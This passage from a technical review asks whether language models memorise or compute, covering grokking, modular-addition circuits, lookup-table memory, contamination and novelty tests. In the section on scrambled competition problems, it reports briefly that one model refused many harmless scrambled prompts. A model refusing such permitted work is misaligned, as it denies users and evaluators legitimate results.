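Merullo and colleagues asked whether the weights a model uses to recite text can be separated from those it uses to reason. They used the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. Suppose each of 1,000 passages depends on its own direction, and all of them also depend on one shared direction. Moving the weights along the shared direction spoils all 1,000 passages, while moving them along one passage's own direction spoils only that passage and hardly changes the average loss. The average loss over many texts should therefore be nearly flat along the directions that store single passages.

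They estimated these curvatures for OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and removed the flattest directions from the feed-forward weights of three layers. They then tested the model on passages it had recited almost perfectly before the change. It now recited 3.4% of those from its training data and 16.1% of a separate set of historical quotations. The table shows how much of its original performance the model kept.

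| Task | Share of original performance |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The model's accuracy fell most on rare facts. It stayed about the same on the largest cities of countries but fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies. In one arithmetic problem, the model set out the same steps as the original model but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260.

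The method also worked on an image classifier. Merullo and colleagues had trained it with 10% of the labels wrong, and at first it repeated 81.6% of the wrong labels. After they removed the flat directions, it repeated 3.5% of them and gave the correct label for 66.5% of the mislabelled images, up from 10.5%. The network had evidently learned enough to classify most of those images correctly, but the memorised wrong labels had overridden what it had learned.

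These results are strong evidence that reciting a passage and following an argument depend on partly different weights. They are weaker evidence about arithmetic because, as Merullo and colleagues acknowledge, a flat direction, which few texts use, could hold either memorised sums or a precise method of calculation that ordinary text seldom needs. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, and the researchers warn that deleted passages may return with further training.

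### Models with a built-in lookup table

Designers can also build a real lookup table into a language model. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe Engram, a memory of this kind developed at the Chinese company DeepSeek. They argue that ordinary transformers waste several layers assembling common names and phrases from their tokens, when a table could supply them in a single step.

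At each position, Engram feeds the last few tokens into a hash function, a fixed formula that turns them into a row number in a table. Each row contains numbers learned in training. There are far more possible phrases than rows, so different phrases sometimes share a row. Engram therefore uses several hash functions and joins the results. It then compares the retrieved numbers with the model's current representation of the text. Based on this comparison, it multiplies the retrieved numbers by a gate, a value between 0 and 1, so an entry that doesn't suit the context has little effect.

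The lookup matches phrases exactly, apart from minor differences such as capital letters, and does not take similarity between phrases into account. A phrase that never occurred in training still gets row numbers, but other phrases may have filled those rows. Any sensible response to such a phrase has to come from the gate and the rest of the network.

Cheng and colleagues tested what share of a language model's parameters should be in a lookup table. They started from a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. They replaced some of the experts with table rows, keeping the total number of parameters and the amount of computation fixed. The models performed best when the table held 20–25% of the parameters that are idle at any one time. In a model with about 10 billion parameters, this lowered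 the loss on new text from 1.7248 to 1.7109. Even with about 60% of these idle parameters in the table, the model did as well as one with only experts.

At 27 billion parameters, the model with a table beat one without it. It scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and gained more on some reasoning tests, including 5.0 points on BBH, a set of difficult problems. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the early layers, which no longer have to reconstruct familiar phrases and so leave more of the network's depth for other work. These are the developers' own results, but the comparison was fair because both models had the same size and used the same amount of computation.

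The loss rose again as the table took up most of the idle parameters. Cheng and colleagues explain that such a model has too little capacity left for reasoning that depends on context, and conclude that memory cannot replace computation in this range.

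## Addition learned as a table and as a calculation

A network can add by storing the answer to every sum or by calculating each answer. Small networks trained on addition sometimes start by storing answers and end up calculating them. Researchers understand the resulting calculation well enough to follow a single sum through it.

### The delayed jump

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with about 400,000 parameters on modular addition and similar operations. Modular addition is how hours add up on a clock. With a modulus of 12, 9 + 5 gives 2, and with a modulus of 97, 60 + 50 gives 13. There are 97² = 9,409 pairs of numbers to add modulo 97. Each network trained on a random share of these pairs, and the rest formed the test set. Every number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the input did not show that 13 comes after 12. The task was like filling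 in the blanks of a large grid from the entries already there.

Their best-known run trained a network on division modulo 97, using half of the possible pairs. Apart from divisions of zero, this is the same task as subtraction modulo 96 with the numbers renamed. The network answered nearly all its training examples correctly within 1,000 steps. Its test accuracy barely changed for the first 100,000 steps and came close to 100% only after almost a million. Power and colleagues named this delayed improvement grokking.

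The delay before the networks generalised grew quickly as the training set shrank. For one operation, which combines permutations of five objects, reducing the training set by one percentage point lengthened the median delay by 40–50% when the set held 25–30% of all examples. With larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose more or less together. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks only memorised their examples, even when they trained on 95% of all possible pairs of x and y.

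### A sum carried out with angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113. The model was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, about 3,800, and generalised to the rest after roughly 10,000 epochs.

The network places the numbers 0 to 112 around a circle, so each number becomes an angle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. Because a full turn leads back to the start, the angle of the sum depends only on its remainder after division by 113. The network represents the angles of a and b by the waves cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), where w = 2πk/113 and the frequency k is the number of times the numbers wind round the circle.

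The attention and feed-forward layers combine these values according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

The last step gives every possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c)).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the highest score goes to the c that equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of 113.

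Take 3 + 4 with a modulus of 5 and k = 1, so that each unit is 72°. The number 3 sits at 216°, with cosine −0.809 and sine −0.588. The number 4 sits at 288°, with cosine 0.309 and sine −0.951. The identities give

cosine of the sum = (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809,

sine of the sum = (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.588.

These are the cosine and sine of 144°, which is the angle of 2. The five possible answers get these scores:

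| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

With a modulus of 113, a single frequency isn't enough, because some wrong answers score 0.998 when the right one scores 1. The network adds the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Only the right answer gets the top score from all five. If the five count equally, the right answer scores 5, its two neighbours score about −2, and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

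### Evidence that the network calculates this way

The symbols had no order at first, but the numbers the network learned to represent them follow a few waves. Of the 512 units in the feed-forward layer, 433 each respond mostly to a single frequency. Nanda and colleagues could also match the network's calculation to the trigonometric identities almost term by term. For frequency 14, for example, the feed-forward layer computes 44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb), and the two coefficients would be equal in the exact identity. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the output scores.

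Better evidence comes from ablation, removing part of a calculation to see what happens. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. Ablation would not have these effects if the frequencies only accompanied the real calculation. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports a similar test on small models trained on modular arithmetic in artificial languages, where a few frequencies were again both sufficient and necessary.

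### What the finished network stores

A full table for addition modulo 113 has 12,769 entries. Each answer takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits, so the table takes about 87,000 bits, of which the training set accounts for about 26,000. Naming five of the 56 distinct frequencies takes fewer than 30 bits. A description of the calculation must also state the identities, but they are the same for every modulus. The calculation therefore passes Freeborn's compression test easily.

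The function has a shorter description after the change, but the network still has about 226,000 weights, and Domingos's kernel formula applies equally before and after.

The finished network still contains a small table, with one row of learned numbers for each of the 113 symbols. The rule generalises to new pairs of familiar symbols because training has filled both rows. It would not generalise to a symbol that never appeared in any training sum, because that symbol's row would hold no useful angle to put into the identities.

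### Three phases of training

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues looked for them in earlier versions of the network, using two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the calculation takes shape. Excluded loss is the loss on the training set when those frequencies are removed, so it is low as long as the network relies on stored answers.

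| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls | – |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises | Falls |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops sharply |

The network gradually builds the calculation during the long period when its test loss hardly changes. The test loss drops, and accuracy suddenly jumps, only when weight decay removes the stored answers, which until then interfere with the predictions for new sums.

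These measures can explain the jump only afterwards, because computing them requires knowing the final frequencies. Developing them also took a lot of manual work on one small network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes grokking as the setting where this kind of measure has worked most completely.

### Why the calculation replaces the table

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain why a network can keep changing after it gets every training example right. The training loss still falls as the network becomes more confident, meaning that the right answer's score rises further above the others. Larger weights produce larger scores, but weight decay penalises them. If two mechanisms fit the training set, training will therefore favour the one that produces the same confidence with smaller weights. Varma and colleagues call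 this mechanism more efficient.

Storing answers takes a larger weight norm (the overall size of the weights) with every added example, whereas a rule takes the same norm for any number of them. As an invented example, suppose the rule needs a norm of 10 and storage needs 1 for every 150 examples. Storage then needs a norm of 6 for 900 examples, which is less than the rule needs, and 20 for 3,000 examples, which is more. Both need the same norm at 1,500 examples, the critical size. Grokking occurs above the critical size if the network also learns the rule more slowly than it stores answers.

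Varma and colleagues tested this with one-layer transformers, mostly on addition modulo 113. To measure the weight norm that pure storage requires, they trained networks on random labels. The norm needed for a given score rose with the number of examples in these networks, but stayed the same in networks that used the trigonometric rule.

The theory also predicted, before anyone had reported it, that a network that has grokked would lose the rule if it continued training on a small enough part of the same data. Varma and colleagues observed this and named it ungrokking. Test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero once the reduced set was below a certain size, and that size did not depend on the strength of weight decay. The network had seen no new examples, so learning new material can't explain the forgetting.

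Near the critical size, the two mechanisms should be about equally efficient, and a network might end up using a mixture of both. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 sums, and at least six settled at a middling test accuracy, 83% in one example. This is weaker support because the theory allows such mixtures but doesn't require them.

The main objection is that grokking can happen without weight decay, as it did in Power and colleagues' division run. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their account incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent itself also tends towards small weights, though more weakly, which would fit the longer delays without weight decay. They also do not explain why the rule takes longer to learn.

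Some explanations of grokking don't involve competition between a table and a rule. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute grokking to the size of the weights. Training loss can be low at any large weight norm, but test loss is low only within a middle range, so a network that starts with large weights fits its training examples first and generalises once its weights have shrunk. They used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic. Varma and colleagues consider this explanation compatible with their theory and treat large starting weights as one possible cause of slow learning. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking even in linear regression.

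A delayed jump in test accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a model has discovered an algorithm. Varma and colleagues produced the grokking curve in a simulation that combined two fixed lookup tables, one with the right test answers and one with wrong ones, and adjusted only how strongly each counted. For modular addition, the evidence for a rule comes from examining the inside of the network.

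### Model size and the two timescales

A network can memorise its training set first only if it has room for it, but Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that not every network above that size groks. They trained two-layer transformers of many widths, mainly on division with half of the possible pairs. Using random labels, they measured a capacity of about 0.785 bits per parameter, far below the 3.5 to 3.6 that Morris and colleagues found for their models.

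For a modulus of 113, the training labels contain about 43,000 bits, which would fit into a model with about 55,000 parameters. But models much larger than needed to store their training sets still generalised without delay.

Song and Ye explain this by comparing two times for each model size. The first is the number of epochs a model needs to fit random labels with the same information content as the real training set. The second is the number it needs to reach 99% test accuracy on the real task. Small models generalise faster than they memorise. As models grow, both times fall, but the time to memorise falls more steeply at first. Consistent grokking should begin at about the size where the two times are equal. For a modulus of 113, their fitted formulas give a size of about 240,000 parameters, more than four times the size needed for storage.

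Across ten prime moduli from 97 to 139, the measured crossing points predicted almost the correct order of the model sizes at which grokking began (rank correlation 0.988), but the predicted sizes were typically 48% too large. The formulas also predicted that no model of any size would grok consistently for moduli above about 168. However, Song and Ye found consistent grokking at 173, 181 and 191, though not at 193, 197 or 199 for any model size they tried.

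The formulas need new constants for each training set-up, and the tests with different depths and starting weights were inconclusive. The time to generalise may also include time the network spent memorising. Still, the small models show that a network can learn the rule without first memorising its examples.

### Two accounts of addition in language models

Large language models learn to add from ordinary text, where sums are a tiny part of what they predict. There are 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and a table of the answers would take about 76,000 bits. A model with billions of parameters could easily store that, so its size is no reason to think it calculates.

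Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the units that produce answers to arithmetic problems in four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. In Llama3-8B, about 200 units in each of the later layers were enough to produce the answers. Most respond to a recognisable pattern in the numbers. In 226 − 68, for example, one unit responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and others may respond because the first number is even. Each unit adds a little to the scores of the answers that fit its pattern, and together they can give 158 the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and regard it as neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation of sums.

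Removing all the units for one kind of pattern lowered accuracy on matching problems by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy fell less on problems that didn't match the pattern. When the model got a problem wrong, it had relevant units, but together they gave too little support to the right answer.

Nikankin and colleagues also followed Pythia-6.9B through training and found that the heuristics developed gradually, with no sign that they replaced another method. But the researchers could not rule out that the model first stored answers, because they started with the first saved version that was already good at arithmetic, after 23,000 of 143,000 steps.

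Kantamneni and Tegmark describe much the same models differently in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent a number by its position on a line and on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, 37 is at seven tenths of a turn and 58 is at eight tenths, so their sum is halfway round, at 5. On the circle with period 100, the sum is at 95. The sum of 67 and 58 is at 25 on that circle, and the position on the line can distinguish 25 from 125.

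To test whether GPT-J uses this representation, researchers gave it a sum and replaced its internal representation of the first number with that of another number. This raised the score of the answer to the sum with the new number by 8.34. A replacement built only from the line and the four circles raised it by 7.21. The same shape fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the shape isn't flexible enough to fit just anything.

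In GPT-J, attention first copies the representations of the two numbers to the last position. The middle feed-forward layers then build the representation of the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers. They suspect that it uses the same trigonometric identities as Nanda and colleagues' network, though nobody has shown this in these models.

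The two accounts overlap. A unit that responds whenever the sum ends in 5 is a heuristic in one and a wave of period 10 in the other. The accounts differ over how well such parts combine to produce the sum, and the models' accuracy suggests that the parts combine imperfectly. An exact procedure would get every sum right, but on the 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J scored 80.5%, Pythia 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

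Both accounts also depend on how a model splits numbers into tokens. The models here treat a number such as 37 as a single token, so they can't simply add digit by digit. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), wave patterns are common across language models, but in models trained on addition from scratch, tokenisation determines whether they appear. Even one-layer transformers do not all add the same way. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that other researchers found an alternative method for modular addition and named it "Pizza" to contrast it with the "Clock" method that Nanda and colleagues discovered.

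### Small tables inside a larger calculation

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced calculations inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A review of the paper describes "lookup table" features in the model's addition. One of them responds when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and favours answers that end in 5. A complete table of final digits needs only 100 entries, but it gives the last digit of 1,016 + 2,249 as well as of 36 + 59. Addition on paper works the same way, since people memorise the sums of single digits and apply them in every column.

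Language models can also reuse one calculation for different tasks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about hours, days and months. To find the month six months after October, the model first works out 10 + 6 = 16 with its ordinary addition and then converts 16 to April, instead of adding on a circle of twelve in much the way the small networks do. The study isolated 28 units that contribute to this. Its findings may not apply to other models.

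There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, too many for any table, so a model that adds them must combine smaller results. Its errors can show where this fails. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) traces wrong digits to the carry from the column on the right. If a digit is one too low, the model has probably lost a carry, and if it is one too high, the model has probably added a carry that wasn't there.

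*AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested several leading models on addition and found that all did badly as the numbers grew longer. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% by GPT-5 and 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025. The models either shifted one number out of line with the other or mishandled a close carry, where the digits in a column add up to 9 or 10 and a small slip changes whether to carry.

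The close-carry errors largely fit a model in which each column with a close carry goes wrong independently with probability p. A sum with n close carries is then correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, that is 82% with 20 close carries and 37% with 100. A table with missing rows would fail on the sums it lacked, and there would be no reason to expect those errors to cluster around the carries.

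## Whether large language models work as lookup tables

Language models' errors on long sums cluster around the carries, which would be odd if the models looked up whole answers. But people who call these models lookup tables rarely mean that they store complete answers to sums. They make several different claims, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

### Four versions of the claim

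The simplest version of the lookup-table view is that a model stores answers and returns them. The Effective Altruism Forum post *against llm reductionism* describes the view that language models are "massive look-up tables" that map inputs directly to outputs. Part of the worry behind this view is that such models will do badly on inputs unlike their training data.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, has described language models as a big curve fitted to a very large dataset. He says they work by memorisation and interpolation, which makes them useful for known tasks but unable to adapt to new ones. The process he describes is closer to the nearest-neighbour rule than to a lookup table.

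In a third version of this view, the model stores methods instead of answers. It is an enormous collection of shallow circuits, each of which does a short calculation. A single pass through the network has a fixed number of layers, so no circuit can take many steps in a row, but one circuit can use the output of another. The "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues found in models doing arithmetic fits this description.

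Cunningham's unfinished draft of April 2026, *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, makes a claim about which tasks models can do, not how they do them. It proposes that a model can do a task "if and only if" it has trained on "sufficiently similar" tasks. Cunningham reasons that models have more training data than people but generalise less well, so a task's rarity should predict model failures better than it predicts human failures. His example is "chmess", or chess with slightly altered rules. A typical person might play chmess a little worse than chess, and a typical model might play it far worse.

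| Version | What the model stores | How it matches a new input | Prediction for unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of answers | Finished answers | Exactly, or nearly so | Failure as soon as the answer changes |
| Memorisation and interpolation | Examples and patterns | By similarity | Accuracy falls with distance from the training data |
| Shallow circuits | Many short calculations | Each circuit responds to its own pattern | Success until the task needs too many steps in a row |
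| Similar tasks | Left open | Left open | Rarity hurts models more than people |

### Why conversation cannot rule out a table

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by lookup alone. Its programmers first list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always makes sense. The list is finite because there are only so many strings of letters that people could type in an hour.

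The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. The programmers might make the replies convincing by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

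Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply in advance. Yet an hour's conversation could not expose the table, because the machine would give a sensible answer to anything the interrogator might ask in that time. Whether behaviour is intelligent must therefore depend partly on what produces it. Philosophers call the machine Blockhead, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares it to retrieval from a hash table. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) observes that the dismissive view of language models in effect treats them as real-world approximations of Blockhead.

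The number of entries a lookup table would need is evidence against one that conversation alone can't provide. Block took an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences and assumed, arbitrarily by his own account, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 such sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) counts 10⁴⁰⁰ entries for 100-word conversations with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that the lookup table works, but that the resources it needs grow exponentially with the length of the conversation.

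Block replied that his machine only had to be logically possible, since he was attacking a definition of intelligence. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't support the claim that an actual model is a table. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, a model with a trillion parameters could hold about 3.6 trillion bits. Storing one yes-or-no bit for each of Block's 10¹⁵ sentences would take about 280 times as much.

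A model can't be tested on every possible sentence, but a random sample is enough to rule out a lookup table. Suppose a word problem contains five numbers, each between 1 and 1,000, giving 10¹⁵ versions. A table with room for 10¹² answers covers one version in a thousand. Apart from lucky guesses, its chance of answering 20 randomly chosen versions correctly is 10⁻⁶⁰. A model of limited size that answers all 20 correctly must therefore be doing some calculation.

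Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a language model would have to memorise infinitely many stimulus-response pairs to cope with unfamiliar inputs. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that their argument describes the task but doesn't establish which algorithm the model uses to do it.

### Familiar problems with small changes

Changing the wording of a question should reveal whether a model has stored the answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) predicts that if a small edit changes the question's meaning, a model that recalls answers may still give the old one, while a model that reasons should give a new one. It also predicts that if the question is paraphrased, the reasoning model should keep its answer, while recall may fail.

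*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) tested language models on familiar tasks with a convention changed, such as addition in base 9 instead of base 10. Digits in base 9 stop at 8, so 15 + 26 is 42 instead of 41. The models did substantially worse on the changed tasks, whether or not they reasoned step by step, though mostly better than chance. GPT-4 usually passed a separate test of whether it understood the new convention, so misunderstanding doesn't fully explain the drop. The above-chance scores are evidence against the view that the models only look up stored answers, but the drop suggests that much of their skill was tied to the usual convention.

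GSM-Symbolic takes school-level word problems from GSM8K, a well-known test, and fills in new names and numbers. According to *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026), models often score lower on these versions than on the originals, which suggests that they had memorised part of the original test. A pure table of answers, however, would score close to zero, because it would contain almost none of the new versions.

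When a model fails a problem whose numbers have been changed, the cause may be its reasoning or its arithmetic, as Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*. They instead kept the mathematics the same and scrambled the text of problems from the AIME, an American competition for school students. In one version the words ran backwards, in another the letters zigzagged across several rows, and in a third the words of two problems alternated. The prompt always explained how to undo the change.

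Of the three leading models tested, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely coped with the scrambled prompts. Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of them, which lowers its score but is weak evidence about its memory. Open-weights models, whose parameters anyone can download, lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average, and some scrambles reduced it to zero.

The leading models' resilience to scrambled text is good evidence that they don't depend on the exact wording, but weaker evidence that they don't rely on stored answers. The problems came from the 2024 and 2025 competitions, and scrambling didn't change the answers, so a model could unscramble the text, recognise the problem and recall its solution.

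A failure is just as hard to interpret. Golikov and colleagues also gave models several unaltered problems in one prompt and scored only the last. The open-weights models did worse on it as the number of earlier problems grew. The last problem was no less familiar than before, so unfamiliarity can't explain the drop, which they attribute to the model's attention being spread over its own earlier working. Scrambled prompts also make models write more before they reach the mathematics, so some of the accuracy lost on those prompts may have the same cause.

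More recent results vary in both quality and outcome. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports that the accuracy of the open model GPT-OSS-120B on an olympiad problem fell from 70% to 20% after experts rewrote the problem without changing its answer. The drop is large, but it comes from one problem chosen as an example. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked models to work out the consequences of imaginary premises in open-ended answers. GPT-5.5 came first with a score of 64.62, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11. These scores show that the task is hard, but there were no matching questions about the real world, so they can't show how much of the difficulty came from the unfamiliar premises.

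### Test questions in the training data

Developers train language models on much of the public web, which includes test questions and their answers, a problem known as contamination. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of contamination in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 faults in real software. A model passes when its repair satisfies automatic checks. OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

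OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had checks that reject correct repairs. Such checks make contamination more serious, because they may require a detail that the problem description omits. A model trained on the original repair can supply that detail, while a model working from the description alone has to guess it. Success on such a problem could therefore reflect memory instead of skill. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful as a measure of coding ability.

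We can estimate how much contamination raises scores by testing models on new questions of the same kind. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites a comparison of GSM8K with GSM1k, a fresh set of similar problems, on which some models scored up to 8% lower. It also cites a finding that reordering multiple-choice answers can lower accuracy on MMLU by up to 13%. The first drop reflects an advantage from having seen the test, but it does not explain most of a high score. The second could come from memorised answer letters or from a general bias towards certain positions.

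Contamination audits therefore show that models store some answers and use them. They can't show that a model has no other way to answer.

### Tracing answers to training documents

A more direct approach is to look for the documents behind an answer. Ruis and colleagues did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), using influence functions, which estimate from gradients how much a training document raised or lowered the probability of a given output. The study covered two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and five million of their training documents.

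For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For simple mathematical problems, the influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the results of the intermediate steps. A document that helped with one problem tended to help with others of the same type. Many of these documents demonstrated a procedure, for example with a formula or code.

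This fits a model that looks up facts and applies methods. It is evidence against a table of answers for mathematics, but it fits the shallow-circuit version well, because that version predicts stored methods. The search covered only a sample of the training data, so the rest may have contained some of the answers. That alone would not explain why the same documents helped with many different problems.

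### A measure of similarity that ignores success

Cunningham's version has a serious logical problem because it fits every possible result. The draft gives no rule for how similar is "sufficiently similar", and nobody outside the developers can inspect the training data of most leading models. A defender can therefore infer that the data contained similar tasks if a model succeeds, and that it did not if the model fails. To test the theory, we need to rank tasks by familiarity before any model attempts them.

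In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) built three sets of 500 chess positions. The first contains common positions, each occurring at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. For the second, they played ten random legal moves for each side and discarded any position found in the database. For the third, they placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, creating positions that would hardly ever arise in a game.

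Each move's score was the amount it worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, according to a strong chess program. The maximum loss was 1,000, and illegal moves also received this score. The table shows the results for two models at their lowest reasoning settings.

| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash, average loss | Gemini 3 Flash, illegal moves | Claude Opus 4.6, average loss | Claude Opus 4.6, illegal moves |
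|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 14.0 | 0.2% | 34.8 | 2.2% |
| After random moves | 207.2 | 8.2% | 434.1 | 17.0% |
| Random pieces | 728.6 | 51.6% | 829.7 | 72.0% |

The decline is steep, and the ranking it follows doesn't depend on how well the models played. But the positions may also differ in difficulty. Leela Chess Zero, a specialised neural network that plays far better than any of the language models, had an average loss of 3.9 on its best set and 53.7 on its worst. Move quality is therefore a poor measure of the effect of familiarity alone, as Pleiss and colleagues accept.

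They put more weight on the illegal moves, because the rules are the same in every position. Someone who had learned how a bishop moves would presumably still know it when the other pieces stood in odd places. However, across all three sets, 14.4% of Claude's answers were not valid chess notation, which is nearly half of the answers counted as illegal. The overall pattern held when the models gave their moves in a second notation, but nobody has tested whether it depends on how the prompt describes the board.

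A table of answers can't explain these results either. Gemini made a legal move in nearly half of the random positions, almost none of which it can have seen before. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason also cut its average loss on random positions by 65%, to 299. Pleiss and colleagues interpret reasoning as mainly amplifying memory, because the loss fell by a larger proportion, 77%, on common positions. However, the gain in points was greatest on random positions. Which comparison matters is debatable, but a pure lookup table would gain nothing from extra time in any position.

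Sharma and Chopra measured how rare each language was by counting its public projects on GitHub. They gave five models the same 80 programming problems in mainstream languages and in five esoteric ones, which were designed to be strange. The prompts included documentation for the language. The last column shows the best score by any model with any prompting method.

| Language | Public projects on GitHub | Best score |
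|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| JavaScript | 648,084 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

The models score far higher in mainstream languages than in esoteric ones, as the similar-tasks version predicts. Within the esoteric group, however, rarity barely predicts scores. Brainfuck has more than 20 times as many projects as Befunge-98 but a lower best score, and the models solved nothing in Whitespace. This is weak evidence because there are only five languages and a handful of solved problems, but it suggests that something besides rarity affects the scores.

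Difficulty is the obvious candidate explanation. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and a Whitespace program consists of spaces, tabs and line breaks. A good Python programmer would struggle with them too. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that the languages are designed to be hard as well as being rare. Testing Cunningham's theory requires separating rarity from difficulty, with some tasks that are rare but easy and others that are common but hard.

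Similarity in form seems to matter. Sharma and Chopra cite a test of rare languages derived from Python, in which worked examples raised accuracy in one language from 16.7% to 30.8%. In the five languages they tested themselves, three worked examples added an average of 0.8 percentage points. We would expect this if the models can apply what they learned from Python to a closely related language but have learned little that applies to a language with a different way of computing.

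### New games, and the same model with two scores

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. As Pleiss and colleagues note, leading models scored below 1% when it came out in March 2026, which seemed to support Chollet's view that models can't adapt to novelty. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

The model probably hadn't stored the solutions, since the foundation doesn't publish the games it uses for official scores, but it may well have trained on similar games. Outsiders can't check, so defenders of the similar-tasks version of the theory can say that the training data had come to include games like those in the test. They may be right, but this defence makes the theory impossible to refute. The result is a bigger problem for anyone who took the March scores as evidence of a fixed limit.

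The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, the program that connects a model to the games. The same model scored 99.9% on the same day with another harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's context. Its training data were just as similar to the games in both cases, so similarity can't explain the 37-point difference. Nor can it explain why GPT-5 improved with more reasoning time, or why the open models solved a problem less often when other problems came before it.

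"If and only if" is therefore too strong. A defender can claim instead that similar training data puts an upper limit on what a model can do, and that the harness and the time available determine how close it gets to that limit. This is reasonable, but a failure then no longer shows that the training data lacked similar tasks.

### Problems that nobody had solved

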